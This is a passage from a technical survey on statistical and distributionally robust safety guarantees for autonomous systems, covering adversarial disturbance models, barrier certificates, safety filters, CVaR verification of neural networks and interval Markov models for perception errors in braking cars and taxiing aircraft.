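The adversary has infinitely many distributions to choose from, so a computer can't try them all. Yang replaces the search over distributions with a search for a curve. If w is a single number, the program looks for numbers a, k and Λ ≥ 0 such that, for every w in the known range,

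vₜ₊₁(f(x, u, w)) ≥ a + k(w−m) − Λ(w−m)²

Under any distribution in the set, the right side averages at least

a − b|k| − cΛσ²

so this is a lower limit on the probability of staying safe. If the range is closed and bounded, the best such limit is exactly the value that the adversary can force. The proof of Chebyshev's inequality in the previous section used a curve of this kind.

The program now has only a few unknowns besides the action, but the inequality has to hold for infinitely many values of w. Yang checks it on a grid that becomes finer as the program runs. In general, this finds only a locally best curve. A poorer curve still gives a valid limit, though a lower one. The more serious danger is that the grid is too coarse and the curve rises above the true values between grid points.

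### The temperature experiment

Yang then tested a case in which engineers get the distribution wrong. The true disturbances were uniform over their range, but the engineers assumed a truncated normal distribution with half the variance. The specification required a safety probability of 0.95. To save energy, both controllers turned the cooling off whenever their rules allowed it.

Starting from 21 °C, the controller designed with the wrong distribution left the safe range in 1,365 of 10,000 simulated runs, a safety rate of about 0.86. The robust controller left it in 5, a safety rate of 0.9995 (the paper gives 0.995, which doesn't match 5 failures in 10,000). The robust controller's rate is far above 0.95 because the uniform distribution isn't the worst one in the set.

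The experiment is hard to repeat exactly because the printed range of the disturbance is about a twelfth as wide as the stated variance requires and the paper doesn't give b and c for this comparison.

The rule for free choices is also flawed. The controller may take any action if every combination of action and disturbance leads to a state from which a safety probability of at least 0.95 is still achievable. Otherwise it takes the safest action. Yang claims that this rule keeps the system safe with probability at least 0.95 for all remaining steps, but a simple counterexample shows that it doesn't.

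Suppose a system has a good state and a risky one. In the good state, it can use energy to stay there or save energy by moving to the risky state. From the risky state, it returns to the good state with probability 0.95 and fails otherwise. Both states meet the 0.95 requirement, since the system could return to the good state and stay there. The rule therefore permits the energy-saving action every time. After ten round trips, the probability of still being safe is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

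The proof treats an average over the possible next states as if it held for each one. A controller that always takes the safest action keeps the guarantee, and so would one that tracked how much of the permitted 5% it had already used. The flaw may also explain part of the 14% failure rate in the experiment. Yang reports no run of the ordinary controller with the correct distribution, so we can't separate the effect of the wrong variance from that of the rule.

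### When can the distribution change at every step?

In the car example, the adversary made the car ahead more likely to brake when it was far away, and a tyre slip more likely when it was close. No single distribution in the ball can make both changes in full, because together they would use twice the permitted radius. For a car that starts far away, the adversary can raise the probability of a collision within two steps to 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006, compared with 0.0004 under the worst fixed distribution and 0.0002 under the estimated one.

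*Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two situations. In the first, an opponent or a changing environment can alter the distribution during the run, as when other drivers react to a car or a road becomes icy halfway through a journey. In the second, the distribution is unknown but fixed, so the game exaggerates the risk by letting an adversary change it. For instance, a thermometer that always reads slightly high pushes the temperature in one direction, while the adversary can push it up near 22 °C and down near 19 °C.

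The exaggeration is on the safe side, because the adversary can still choose to keep the distribution fixed. Engineers accept it mainly for computational reasons. The backward recursion works because the adversary's choice at one step doesn't restrict its choice at the next. If the adversary had to keep the same distribution throughout, the program would have to handle all the steps at once, which Chen and colleagues describe as intractable.

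The game also covers disturbances that depend on each other, as long as the distribution of each one, given everything that has happened so far, lies in the set. But engineers usually build the set from pooled data. If 10% of the data was recorded in fog, the pooled distribution gives fog a probability of 0.1, while a car that is already in fog will almost certainly still be in it a second later. A set that contains only distributions close to the pooled one excludes the distribution that applies to this car, so the adversary can't choose it.

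If the true distribution lies outside the set, the safety probability of the robust policy can fall below v₀. It falls by at most Tξ if the true distribution at every step is within a total variation distance ξ of some member of the set. For the 18 steps of the temperature experiment, a distance of 0.01 could put the safety probability up to 0.18 below v₀.

### Reaching a target as well as staying safe

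Chen and colleagues extend the method to reach-avoid specifications, which require a system to reach a target without leaving the safe set on the way. The recursion changes little. A state in the target has value 1, a state outside the safe set has value 0, and the max-inf step applies to all other states.

They also replace the limits on mean and variance with a Wasserstein ball around a set of sampled disturbances. If sample ŵᵢ has probability pᵢ and the radius is ε, the adversary's best result for a given action is the largest value, over λ ≥ 0, of

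−λε + Σ pᵢ min over w of [ vₜ₊₁(f(x, u, w)) + λ|w − ŵᵢ| ]

The adversary can replace each sample with a more harmful disturbance, but incurs a penalty of λ for each unit of distance between the two. This corresponds to the λ formula in the previous section, but for a probability of safety.

In their main experiment, a heating system had to bring a room from about 23.7 °C to between 24.4 and 24.6 °C within 12 steps, without leaving the range from 23 to 26 °C. The required probability of doing this was 0.9. They designed controllers from a few sampled disturbances, 100 times for each combination of sample size and radius, and computed how each would perform under the true distribution. A controller succeeded if it met the requirement from every starting temperature they checked.

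| Samples | Radius | Successful robust controllers | Successful ordinary controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 99% | 54% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 100% | 66% |
| 10 | 0.025 | 99% | 68% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 100% | 74% |
| 40 | 0.005 | 100% | 86% |

The ordinary controllers were very sensitive to small sampling errors. In one trial with five samples, the sample mean was off by 0.047 °C and the probability of success fell to 0.35.

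The theorem doesn't fully explain the robust controllers' success, because it requires the true distribution to be inside the ball. Since the disturbances were uniform between −0.12 and 0.12 °C, we can calculate how often it was. With one sample and a radius of 0.1, the true distribution is outside the ball in about 18% of trials. With 40 samples, its distance from the ball's center averages about 0.012, more than twice the radius. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their formal analysis doesn't guarantee the 100% success rate. A little extra caution was enough in this system, but radii this small may not be enough in another.

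### Avoiding the grid with a barrier certificate

The recursion needs a value for every state at every step, and the number of states on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with four variables needs 100 million points, and an aircraft model with twelve needs 10²⁴. Yang notes that the dual form makes the calculation at each point possible but doesn't remove this exponential growth. Chen and colleagues add that the number of constraints at each point typically grows exponentially with the number of disturbance variables.

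A barrier certificate avoids the grid by bounding the risk with a single function B, which is never negative and acts as a danger score. It has to meet three conditions:

- B is at most η in every permitted starting state.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any state, the expected value of B rises by at most κ in one step.

The probability of staying safe for T steps is then at least

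1 − (η + κT)

If κ is 0, this is Ville's inequality, which the betting method for confidence sequences also uses.

The bound depends heavily on the choice of function. In one example system, the state halves at each step and then receives a normally distributed push with a standard deviation of 0.1. The state starts between −0.5 and 0.5 and is unsafe if its absolute value reaches 0.9. With B(x) = (x/0.9)², η is 0.31 and κ is 0.012, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe is only 0.63 after 5 steps and reaches zero after 56. With B(x) = (x/0.9)⁸, η is 0.009 and κ is about 0.00001, so the guaranteed probability is still 0.99 after 100 steps. A low bound may therefore mean only that the program found a poor certificate.

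Chen and colleagues use a mirror image of this function, which measures safety instead of danger, and require the condition on its expected value to hold for every distribution in a Wasserstein ball. When the system's equations are polynomial, an optimisation method called sum-of-squares programming can search for the certificate and a controller together. For a system with four state variables, they found a certificate that started at 0.96 and fell by at most 0.0004 per step, which guarantees a safety probability of 0.92 over 100 steps. The system stayed safe in 98% of simulated runs. This version can't guarantee that a system reaches a target.

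Both approaches require the function f. Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, in *LUCID* (2026), learn a certificate from data when engineers don't know f, for example because the controller is a neural network inside a complicated simulator. The program needs a set of observed transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. (The example system above is the one they use to explain it.)

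The program uses these transitions to estimate how the expected value of any smooth function changes in one step, and it surrounds the estimate with an ambiguity set to allow for errors. It builds B from a limited number of sine and cosine waves, which makes the three conditions linear in the unknown coefficients. With a calculated safety margin, the conditions need to be checked at only finitely many points, and an ordinary linear program finds the certificate. The result covers every state in the starting set, whereas a simulation test covers only the states from which it starts. The published version certifies an existing controller but doesn't design one.

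The guarantee requires independent transitions, a fully observed state, and a large enough radius for the ambiguity set. Casablanca and colleagues make the radius adjustable and say that the certificate is statistically correct "given an appropriate robustness radius". If the radius is too small, the true κ may be larger than the computed value, and the resulting error in the bound grows with the length of the run. Over 100 steps, underestimating κ by 0.001 makes the true bound 0.1 lower than the computed one.

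### A filter that simulates before it acts

Cherenson and colleagues check only the current state instead of computing a value for every state. Their program, DRS-gatekeeper, is a safety filter, which lets an ordinary controller run and intervenes when necessary. It also has a backup policy, such as slowing down and circling, that is meant to bring the system into a region where it can remain safely.

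At each time step, the filter tests up to M possible moments for switching from the ordinary controller to the backup. It tests each moment with N simulated runs, using the method from the previous section. A run counts as a failure if its margin from danger is at most L × ε, where ε is the radius and L limits how fast the margin can change with the disturbances. The filter accepts a moment if the upper confidence limit on its failure probability is low enough.

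It then plans to switch at the latest accepted moment, or keeps its previous plan if it accepts none. Because it chooses among M candidates, it uses a smaller error rate of 1 − (1−δ)^(1/M) for each.

The limit must also account for failures of the backup policy. If the backup policy fails with probability at most a after reaching its safe region, and the whole plan is allowed to fail with probability at most q, the simulated part may fail with probability at most (q−a)/(1−a). With q = 0.1 and a = 0.05, this limit is 0.053. With 50 candidate moments, 1,000 runs for each and δ = 0.1, the filter then accepts a moment only if at most 33 of its runs fail.

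The radius applies to the whole sequence of disturbances in a run, so the adversary can't use the full radius again at every step. But a small error that persists over many steps requires a larger radius. If the distance is Euclidean, a shift of 0.01 in each of 100 disturbances requires a radius of 0.1.

To check the guarantee, Cherenson and colleagues simulated a vehicle near an obstacle and estimated each plan's true failure probability from 10,000 runs. Over 100 trials in each of eight settings, the filter's chosen plan met the specification in 94% to 100% of trials, above the required 90%. They constructed the estimated distribution so that the true one was within the radius, so the test confirms the statistical guarantee but not the choice of radius.

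The guarantee applies to each plan separately. The filter makes a new plan at every step, and each new plan may again fail with the full permitted probability, as in the counterexample to Yang's rule. This seems to have happened in another experiment with 25 starting states. With q = 0.5, the vehicle completed only 3 of 25 runs safely, far below half, and with q = 0.05 it completed 22. Cherenson and colleagues note that lowering q and δ over time would give a guarantee for the whole run but make the filter more cautious.

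With q = 0.1, the filter still kept the vehicle safe in 24 of 25 runs, compared with 7 for the best of four other methods. For two of those four, a run also counted as unsafe if the method failed to find any solution. The filter took about 0.02 seconds per decision. Increasing the radius from 0.01 to 0.5 made the filter more cautious and raised the average time to reach the goal from 7.5 to 10.1 seconds.

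They also tested the filter on a simulated racing car and an F-16 fighter jet. With realistic noise, the filter raised the car's share of safe half laps from 76% to 92% and reduced its average speed by less than 1 m/s. It raised the jet's share of safe flights through a narrow canyon from 40% to 88%.

These are useful improvements, but the theorem doesn't fully cover them. Cherenson and colleagues designed both backup policies by hand and did not prove that they work. Without a proven backup policy, the guarantee extends only to the end of the simulated horizon, half a second for the car. Cherenson and colleagues also set the constants L in advance. For the car, L is 2 and the radius is 0.25, so the filter counts any run that comes within half a metre of the edge of the track. If the true L were 4, the margin should have been a full metre, and the filter would have missed some runs that a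 permitted change in the disturbances could turn into failures.

### How bad are the failures?

All these guarantees limit how often a system fails, but they don't account for how severe each failure is. Suppose two braking systems each overshoot the stopping line in 1% of encounters, one by 10 centimetres and the other by 10 metres. They have the same failure probability but a different conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss in the worst share s of cases. If the loss is the overshoot distance and s = 1%, CVaR is 10 centimetres for the first system and 10 metres for the second.

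*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) applies worst-case conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) to neural networks with uncertain inputs. CVaR is the average of the worst fraction s of losses, and the worst-case CVaR is its highest value over an ambiguity set containing every input distribution with a given mean and covariance. The loss is positive when the output is unsafe, and the specification requires the worst-case CVaR to be at most zero. This requirement also limits the failure probability to s. For example, if the average of the worst 10% of losses isn't positive, at most 10% of outputs can be unsafe.

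For a loss that depends linearly on the uncertain input, the worst-case CVaR is the mean loss plus √((1−s)/s) standard deviations. At s = 10%, the margin is three standard deviations, the same as Chebyshev's inequality requires for a failure probability of 10%. In the earlier example, where detection distances have a mean of 70 metres and a standard deviation of 10, this means that at most 10% of detections happen at 40 metres or less. The same margin also ensures that the latest 10% happen at 40 metres or more on average.

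A requirement on an average can still allow a very bad case. At s = 10%, a car that overshoots the line by 10 metres in one encounter in 1,000 meets the requirement if it stops about 10 centimetres short in the rest of the worst 10% of encounters. Ruling out such an overshoot requires a smaller s or a separate limit on overshoot.

To verify a network, Kishida describes the inputs, the neurons and the safety requirement by quadratic inequalities, building on earlier work by Fazlyab and colleagues. For example, a common type of neuron turns an input z into the output y = max(0, z), which satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y−z) = 0. A semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation over matrices, then combines the inequalities to show that the loss at the output never exceeds a quadratic loss at the input. Since a smaller loss can't have a larger CVaR, it is enough to bound the CVaR of the quadratic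 loss, and this bound depends only on the input's mean and covariance.

The matrix has one row for each input and hidden neuron, plus one extra row, so it would have about 100 million entries for a network with 10,000 neurons. The method can also fail to certify a safe network, because the inequalities describe the neurons only approximately.

Kishida's experiments cover classification and a neural network that controls a linear system with two state variables, under both light-tailed and heavy-tailed inputs. They illustrate how a smaller s takes more account of extreme events but makes the certified result more conservative.

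Engineers have to know the mean and covariance in advance, and the ambiguity set has no counterpart to Yang's b and c. If the true standard deviation of the detection distance is 12 metres instead of 10, the guaranteed average for the latest 10% of detections falls from 40 metres to 34. Kishida recommends allowing for errors in these estimates when choosing s, and checking the CVaR on data not used in the estimates. When s is small, that check has little data to work with, like any test for rare failures. With s = 1%, only ten of 1,000 results are used to compute the average.

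## How do many uncertain probabilities combine into one system guarantee?

The running example has only one estimated probability, but a realistic model of a braking car has dozens, because the detector's miss rate changes with distance, speed and light. Engineers have to estimate each rate from its own share of the test data. To check the car against one threshold, they need to combine these uncertain rates into a single upper bound on the failure probability of a run, usually with an interval Markov model.

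### Finding the worst case one state at a time

A Markov chain describes a system as a finite set of states, with a probability for each move from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state. In an interval Markov model, which Robert Givan, Sonia Leach and Thomas Dean described in 2000, each probability can take any value in an interval.

The worst-case safety probability comes from the same backward recursion as in the game between controller and adversary. At each state, the adversary now picks any transition probabilities that lie in their intervals and add up to 1. Its best choice takes three steps:

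1. Give each possible next state the lower end of its interval.
2. Work out how much probability is left.
3. Give the most dangerous next state as much of it as the interval allows, then the second most dangerous, and so on until none is left.

Suppose a car can move to three states. The second column of the table gives the probability that the car stays safe for the rest of the run after reaching each state.

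| Next state | Safe from there | Estimate | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.90 to 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Close | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Very close | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.03 | 0.03 |

The lower ends add up to 0.925, which leaves 0.075. "Very close" can take 0.025 of this before it reaches its upper limit of 0.03. The remaining 0.05 goes to "close", which raises it to 0.07. The worst-case safety probability is therefore

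0.90 × 0.999 + 0.07 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.60 = 0.986

No other choice gives a lower result, because any further change would move probability from a more dangerous state to a safer one. The estimates alone give 0.994, so the intervals raise the failure probability by a factor of about 2.5.

The program repeats this for every state at each step, working backwards from the end of the run. If the model leaves open what happens next, for example because a car somewhere in a 5-metre stretch of road could end up in either of two other stretches, the program uses the less safe possibility.

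As in that game, the adversary may change the probabilities from step to step. This can make the result too pessimistic but not too optimistic, as long as every true probability lies in its interval.

### Making all the intervals hold together

That last condition is hard to meet with ordinary 95% intervals. If a model has 40 of them, and each independently has a 5% chance of missing its true value, all 40 contain their true values only about 13% of the time.

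The usual remedy is the union bound. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so if each of m intervals has an error rate of δ/m, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most δ. This holds whether or not the errors are independent.

Dividing the 200 metres of road ahead into 5-metre bins gives m = 40, so each interval gets an error rate of 0.05/40 = 0.00125. For 3 misses in 1,000, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit rises from 0.0077 to 0.0127. Even with 1,000 intervals it would rise only to 0.0166, because the limit grows roughly with log(1/δ).

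Dividing the test data usually raises the upper limits more than the union bound does. If the team has 1,000 obstacles, each of the 40 bins gets 25. A bin with no misses then has an upper limit of 0.23 on its miss probability. Without the union bound, the limit would still be 0.11.

### A taxiing aircraft

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its neural network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of the line's direction.

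They divided position into five classes and heading into three, and ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which they knew the right answers. They recorded the results in confusion matrices, which count how often the network gives each answer for each true state. This is the one for heading:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
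| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the probabilities for a Markov chain. For instance, TaxiNet misclassifies a right heading as a left one with probability 211/1,972, or 0.107. Simple models of the controller and the aircraft make up the rest of the chain, so its size doesn't depend on the size of the network or the detail in the images.

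In one possible failure, the aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead. Errors in TaxiNet's estimates make the controller turn right, with a published probability of 0.27, which leaves the aircraft to the right of the line and pointing right. From there, the controller wrongly turns right again with a published probability of 0.037, and the aircraft exceeds the heading limit. Together, these errors cause a failure within two steps about 1% of the time.

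PRISM, a program that calculates such probabilities exactly, can analyse a 30-step run in less than a tenth of a second. But the calculation uses the measured shares as if they were the true probabilities. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also used FACT, which computes a confidence interval for the system's failure probability. FACT first derives an algebraic formula for this probability, with a symbol for each unknown transition probability. It then uses the counts to compute intervals that hold simultaneously for all the unknowns, and finds the formula's lowest and highest values over these intervals.

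The same symbol stands for a transition throughout a run, so the transition's probability can't change between steps as it can in an interval Markov model. This avoids one source of pessimism, but the calculation quickly becomes too large. Păsăreanu and colleagues could not complete it within two hours for run lengths above four.

Even that required leaving out transitions that never occurred in the test data, such as mistaking a left heading for a right one. In one comparison at a run length of three, this reduced the computing time from 141 seconds to 6 and hardly changed the interval. But the test doesn't show that these transitions are impossible. With no left-for-right mistakes in 2,101 images, the 95% upper limit on their probability is still 0.0014, which could matter if such a mistake led straight to a failure. FACT was also unreliable for probabilities near one in a million, where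 its intervals did not always widen as the confidence level rose. The researchers suspect a numerical problem in the optimiser.

They tried to make the system safer with a run-time guard, which checks for patterns of activity inside the network that often accompany large errors. If it detects one, the system discards the image and takes another, and it aborts after ten rejected images in a row. The guard accepted 82% of the images, and heading accuracy on those was 76%, compared with 70% on all images. The calculated failure probabilities were also lower with the guard.

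### When performance changes within a state

TaxiNet's confusion matrix gives one set of probabilities for every position within a class. A real detector's performance changes continuously, and in the emergency braking study from the first section, confidence intervals alone were not enough when the distance bins were wide. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore add a second margin. They

1. divide the distance to the obstacle into bins,
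2. compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection probability in each bin, using the union bound to set the confidence level, and
3. widen each interval at both ends by an estimate of how much the detection probability changes across the bin.

For the last step, they fit a logistic regression to all the data, which gives an S-shaped curve of detection probability against distance. The amount they add for each bin is the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values in that bin. The Clopper–Pearson interval covers the average detection probability in the bin, and the probability at any one distance can't differ from that average by more than the full change across the bin.

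In one of their experiments, they replaced the neural network with a synthetic detector whose true detection probability at x metres was

1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x−35)))

This is 0.95 at 5 metres, 0.50 at 35 metres and 0.18 at 50 metres. The formula shows why the choice of bin width is a compromise. Suppose a team has 200 test images for every metre of a 200-metre road and wants 95% confidence in all the bins together. Around 35 metres, the interval for a 10-metre bin extends about 0.28 either side of the measured rate, almost entirely because the detection probability changes within the bin. The interval for a half-metre bin extends 0.20 either side, almost entirely because the bin has only 100 images. A 2-metre bin has a narrower interval than both, extending 0.14 either side.

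They then combine the perception intervals with a model of the controller and the car. They prove that, with at least the chosen confidence, the true probability of safety lies between the lowest and highest values computed from the combined model. The proof assumes that the model of the controller and car includes every movement the real car could make, and that the logistic curve changes across each bin by at least as much as the true detection probability does.

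The second requirement is the weak point, because the team doesn't know the true change. A logistic curve in one variable has only two parameters, so it can't follow a local dip. If the detector had trouble with obstacles between 20 and 22 metres away, for example, the curve would miss the dip and the added margin could be too small. Cleaveland and colleagues say the assumption "has been largely upheld" in their case studies, and leave its theory to future work.

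They tested the method on a car that starts 50 metres from a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and brakes only when it detects the obstacle. For the version with a real neural network, YOLO11, they collected images from 500 approaches at a constant 6 m/s in the CARLA simulator. In 500 separate braking runs, the car crashed 330 times, which gave a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.70 for the true crash probability. The table shows when each model's range of safety probabilities contained the measured value.

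| Perception model | Synthetic detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Raw detection rates | Much like the next row, but with narrower ranges | Never |
| Confidence intervals only | Only with very narrow bins | Only with narrow bins |
| Intervals from the logistic regression | Almost the same result as with the true probabilities | Not with narrow bins |
| Confidence intervals with added margin | Every bin width | Every bin width |

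(Even the raw rates give a range, because the model of the car leaves some movements open.)

Relying on the logistic curve alone worked with the synthetic detector because the true probabilities followed a logistic curve. It was less reliable with YOLO11, where they didn't. The full method uses the same curve to estimate the changes within bins, so it could have the same problem.

The full method always gave valid results, but Cleaveland and colleagues describe them as quite conservative when the bins are wide. In the synthetic experiment, the range still contained the true value when they reduced the added margin to 70% of its calculated size.

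Some of this extra caution may have hidden a problem with the data. The 500 approaches produced 181,000 images, or about one every 0.6 metres. A 5-metre bin therefore contains about 4,300 images, but about nine come from each approach and look almost the same. Clopper–Pearson counts them all as independent tests. If the nine images always gave the same result, the bin would contain only 500 independent tests, and its confidence interval should be about three times as wide.

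### Estimating fewer probabilities

Every extra interval takes some of the data and some of the permitted error rate, so it helps to remove any that the answer doesn't need. Meggendorfer and colleagues found several ways to do this when engineers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are:

- If a state has only two possible successors, one estimate is enough, since the other probability is whatever remains.
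- If failure is certain or impossible from a state whatever its transition probabilities are, there is no need to estimate them.
- If the system can move freely within a group of states until it chooses to leave, only the transitions out of the group matter.
- If a state can be reached in only one way, engineers can estimate the probability of passing through it as a single number instead of estimating each step separately.

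They first calculated how many samples they would need in the worst case to estimate every relevant probability to a given precision. The baseline was Hoeffding's inequality with the permitted error divided equally among all transitions. The table gives the factor by which each change reduced the number of samples across their benchmark models.

| Change | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson intervals | 1.28 | 1.44 |
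| One estimate for two successors | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Multiplying independent confidence levels | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Merging groups of states | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| Merging steps in a chain | 1.23 | 2.01 |
| All general changes together | 1.75 | 3.09 |
| Also removing what one question doesn't need | 91 | 1,579 |

The gain from Clopper–Pearson is small here because the calculation assumes the worst case, a probability of one half. The gain is much larger for rare failures, as in the running example. The third row replaces the union bound with a calculation that uses the independence of data from different states. With 40 independent intervals, this would raise each interval's permitted error rate only from 0.00125 to 0.00128, so the union bound loses almost nothing by ignoring independence.

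By far the largest gains came from the question itself, and a second experiment measured them on actual data. For each of nine problems, Meggendorfer and colleagues gave the baseline a fixed set of samples, then looked for the smallest part of that set with which their own methods gave an equally precise answer. Their methods needed 2 to 134 times fewer samples, and at least 14 times fewer in six of the problems. In the best case, they matched the baseline's precision with 455 samples instead of 61,140.

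Some of these answers were too imprecise to be of much use, though. In one problem, a wireless network with a deadline, the baseline used 2.5 million samples and located the probability only to within 0.91. The new methods reached the same precision with 179,000 samples.

### Combining tests with proofs

Engineers can sometimes prove part of a safety claim, or take it from a supplier's specification, and save their tests for the rest. *ScenicProver* organises this with contracts. Each contract states what a component guarantees and under what assumptions, such as "if the car ahead is wide enough, the radar's error stays below a given limit". The evidence for a contract can be

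- simulated tests, with a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound on how often the contract holds,
- a proof that the program checks with Lean 4, a proof assistant, or
- an assumption, with a stated probability and confidence.

If two contracts hold with probability at least p₁ and p₂, both hold together with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1

The union bound applies to component failures as well as to errors in the intervals. If perception meets its contract 95% of the time and the brakes meet theirs 99% of the time, both do so at least 94% of the time, however their failures are related.

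*ScenicProver* assumes that two pieces of evidence are independent and multiplies their confidence levels, so two results at 99.9% give a combined confidence of 99.8%. The assumption matters little, because the union bound gives 99.8% without it.

The main case study is an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The radar is guaranteed to be accurate when the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser is guaranteed to be accurate when the air is free of rain and snow. The camera has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. When the radar and laser are both accurate, the median is provably accurate regardless of what the camera reports. The conditions for both guarantees hold in 35% of the simulated scenes, so the program tests only the other 65%.

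After eight hours of testing, this method guaranteed with 99.8% confidence that the car would keep its distance with probability at least 94.59%. Testing the whole system for the same time gave a bound of 91.55% at the same confidence. In a second case study, of a drone flying along a wall in wind, the method gave 99.81% and whole-system testing gave 99.61%, both at 99.9% confidence. Proof and assumption covered 53% of the scenes in the drone study.

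The drone result is about what skipping tests would produce. If nothing failed, the two figures correspond to roughly 3,600 and 1,800 successful runs, and skipping 53% of the scenes lets a team cover about twice as many in the same time. The braking result is harder to explain this way, because skipping 35% of the scenes lets a team cover only about 1.5 times as many, yet the combined method did better in 15 minutes than whole-system testing did in eight hours. The assumptions therefore probably also removed failures that the whole-system tests had recorded.

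The braking guarantee depends heavily on assumptions, including the sensor guarantees, an accurate speedometer, and brakes that slow the car as expected at least 99% of the time, with 99.9% confidence. The paper suggests that outside testing or manufacturers could supply such figures, but the case study doesn't test them. The guarantee also applies only to the simulated system.

With contracts, engineers who change one component don't have to test the others again. Writing the proofs used to be a serious obstacle. Those for the braking system took a long time to write by hand, but Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. An error by the AI can't invalidate the result, because the program that checks each proof also generates the statements to be proved.

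### When errors happen together

Dependence between failures has little effect on a system that needs all its parts to work. If two parts each fail 1% of the time, at least one fails in 1.99% of cases if the failures are independent, and in at most 2% if they are not. Dependence matters much more for a system that fails only when both parts do. Such a system fails in 0.01% of cases if the failures are independent, but in 1% if the parts always fail together.

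The car in the running example collides only when both looks miss. We have used p² for this probability so far, but it is p if the second look always misses when the first one does. The table compares the resulting limits with the permitted 1 collision in 10,000 encounters.

| Bound on the miss rate | Collisions per 10,000, independent looks | Collisions per 10,000, looks that fail together |
|---|---|---|
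| Hoeffding | 17 | 420 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 2.7 | 163 |
| Chernoff | 0.88 | 94 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.60 | 77 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.60 | 77 |

If the looks fail together, the detector misses the requirement under every bound. Even the raw estimate of 0.003 would mean 30 collisions. Compared with using Clopper–Pearson and assuming independent looks, switching to Hoeffding's bound raises the number of collisions by a factor of nearly 30, while assuming that the looks fail together raises it by a factor of 129.

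Partial dependence is enough to fail the detector. If the misses have correlation ρ, the probability of missing twice is

p² + ρp(1−p)

With p at its Clopper–Pearson limit of 0.0077, the car meets the specification only if ρ is at most 0.005. If the true miss rate were 0.003, ρ could be as high as 0.03. At that miss rate, a correlation of 0.60, about what Gottschalk and colleagues measured between their classifiers, would give 18 collisions in 10,000 encounters.

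An interval Markov model doesn't solve this problem by itself. If the interval for the chance of a miss on each look goes up to 0.0077, the worst case for two looks is still 0.0077², or 0.6 collisions in 10,000. Like an ambiguity set built from pooled data, the interval excludes the much higher chance of a second miss after a first in thick fog.

The taxiing model has the same weakness. It treats errors in position and heading as independent, and each new image as independent of the last. The calculated chance that the run-time guard rejects ten images in a row is therefore 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. The real chance may be higher, because bad light that causes the first rejection will probably last through the next nine images.

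Light strongly affects TaxiNet. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) found that it estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. If half of all journeys are bright and half are dark, and errors are independent once the light is known, the chance of ten wrong headings in a row is about 2 in 10,000. A model that pools the images and treats errors as independent gives about 2 in a million, which is about 90 times too low.

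Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate Markov chain for each condition. For each stretch of a journey, they calculate the probability of failing from each starting state and the probability of ending in each of the other states. They can then join the stretches in any order. In the simplest case, where the aircraft always starts a stretch in the same state, a bright stretch with a failure probability of 0.01 followed by a dark one with 0.05 gives

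0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595

They also derive rules that limit the failure probability when the order or number of stretches isn't known in advance. The transition probabilities are still raw proportions from the test images, so a guarantee that allowed for sampling error would need a confidence interval for each probability in each condition.

Separating the conditions can also change whether the car in the running example passes. An overall miss rate of 0.003 could mean that the detector misses 3% of obstacles in fog and none elsewhere, with fog in 10% of encounters. If the two looks are independent within the fog, the car has 0.9 collisions in 10,000 encounters and just passes. The same overall rate could also mean that the detector misses 30% of obstacles in dense fog and none elsewhere, with dense fog in 1% of encounters. Under the same independence assumption, the car then has 9 collisions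 in 10,000 encounters and fails.

This works only if the engineers know which conditions cause shared errors. If they don't, they can treat the two looks as one event, as Meggendorfer and colleagues do with steps in a chain, and count the encounters in which both miss. This count reflects any dependence between the looks, known or unknown, provided that the encounters are independent. But the engineers then have to show directly that a double miss happens at most once in 10,000 encounters, which takes 29,956 encounters without one.

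## How is a component's requirement derived from the system's?

The calculations so far checked a measured component against the system's threshold. A team that hasn't built the component yet has the inverse problem of finding every kind of component that would meet that threshold.

In the running example, the miss rate may be at most 0.01 if the two looks are independent. If the misses can be correlated, the requirement limits the miss rate p and the correlation ρ together. The collision probability, p² + ρp(1−p), must be at most 0.0001, which gives a highest permitted ρ for each p.

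| Miss rate | Highest permitted correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 0.003 | 0.030 |
| 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 0.0001 | 1 |

The team can build a moderately accurate detector whose two looks fail almost independently, or a very accurate one whose looks always fail together. If the team knows all the acceptable combinations of accuracy and independence, it can choose whichever detector is cheaper to build.

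Most systems have no such formula, only a simulator. Let η be a setting, meaning one combination of component characteristics, and let P_fail(η) be the system's failure probability with that setting. The task is to find the safe set

I = { η : P_fail(η) < q }

where q is the system's threshold. The simulator only shows whether each run failed, so P_fail(η) has to be estimated separately for every setting.

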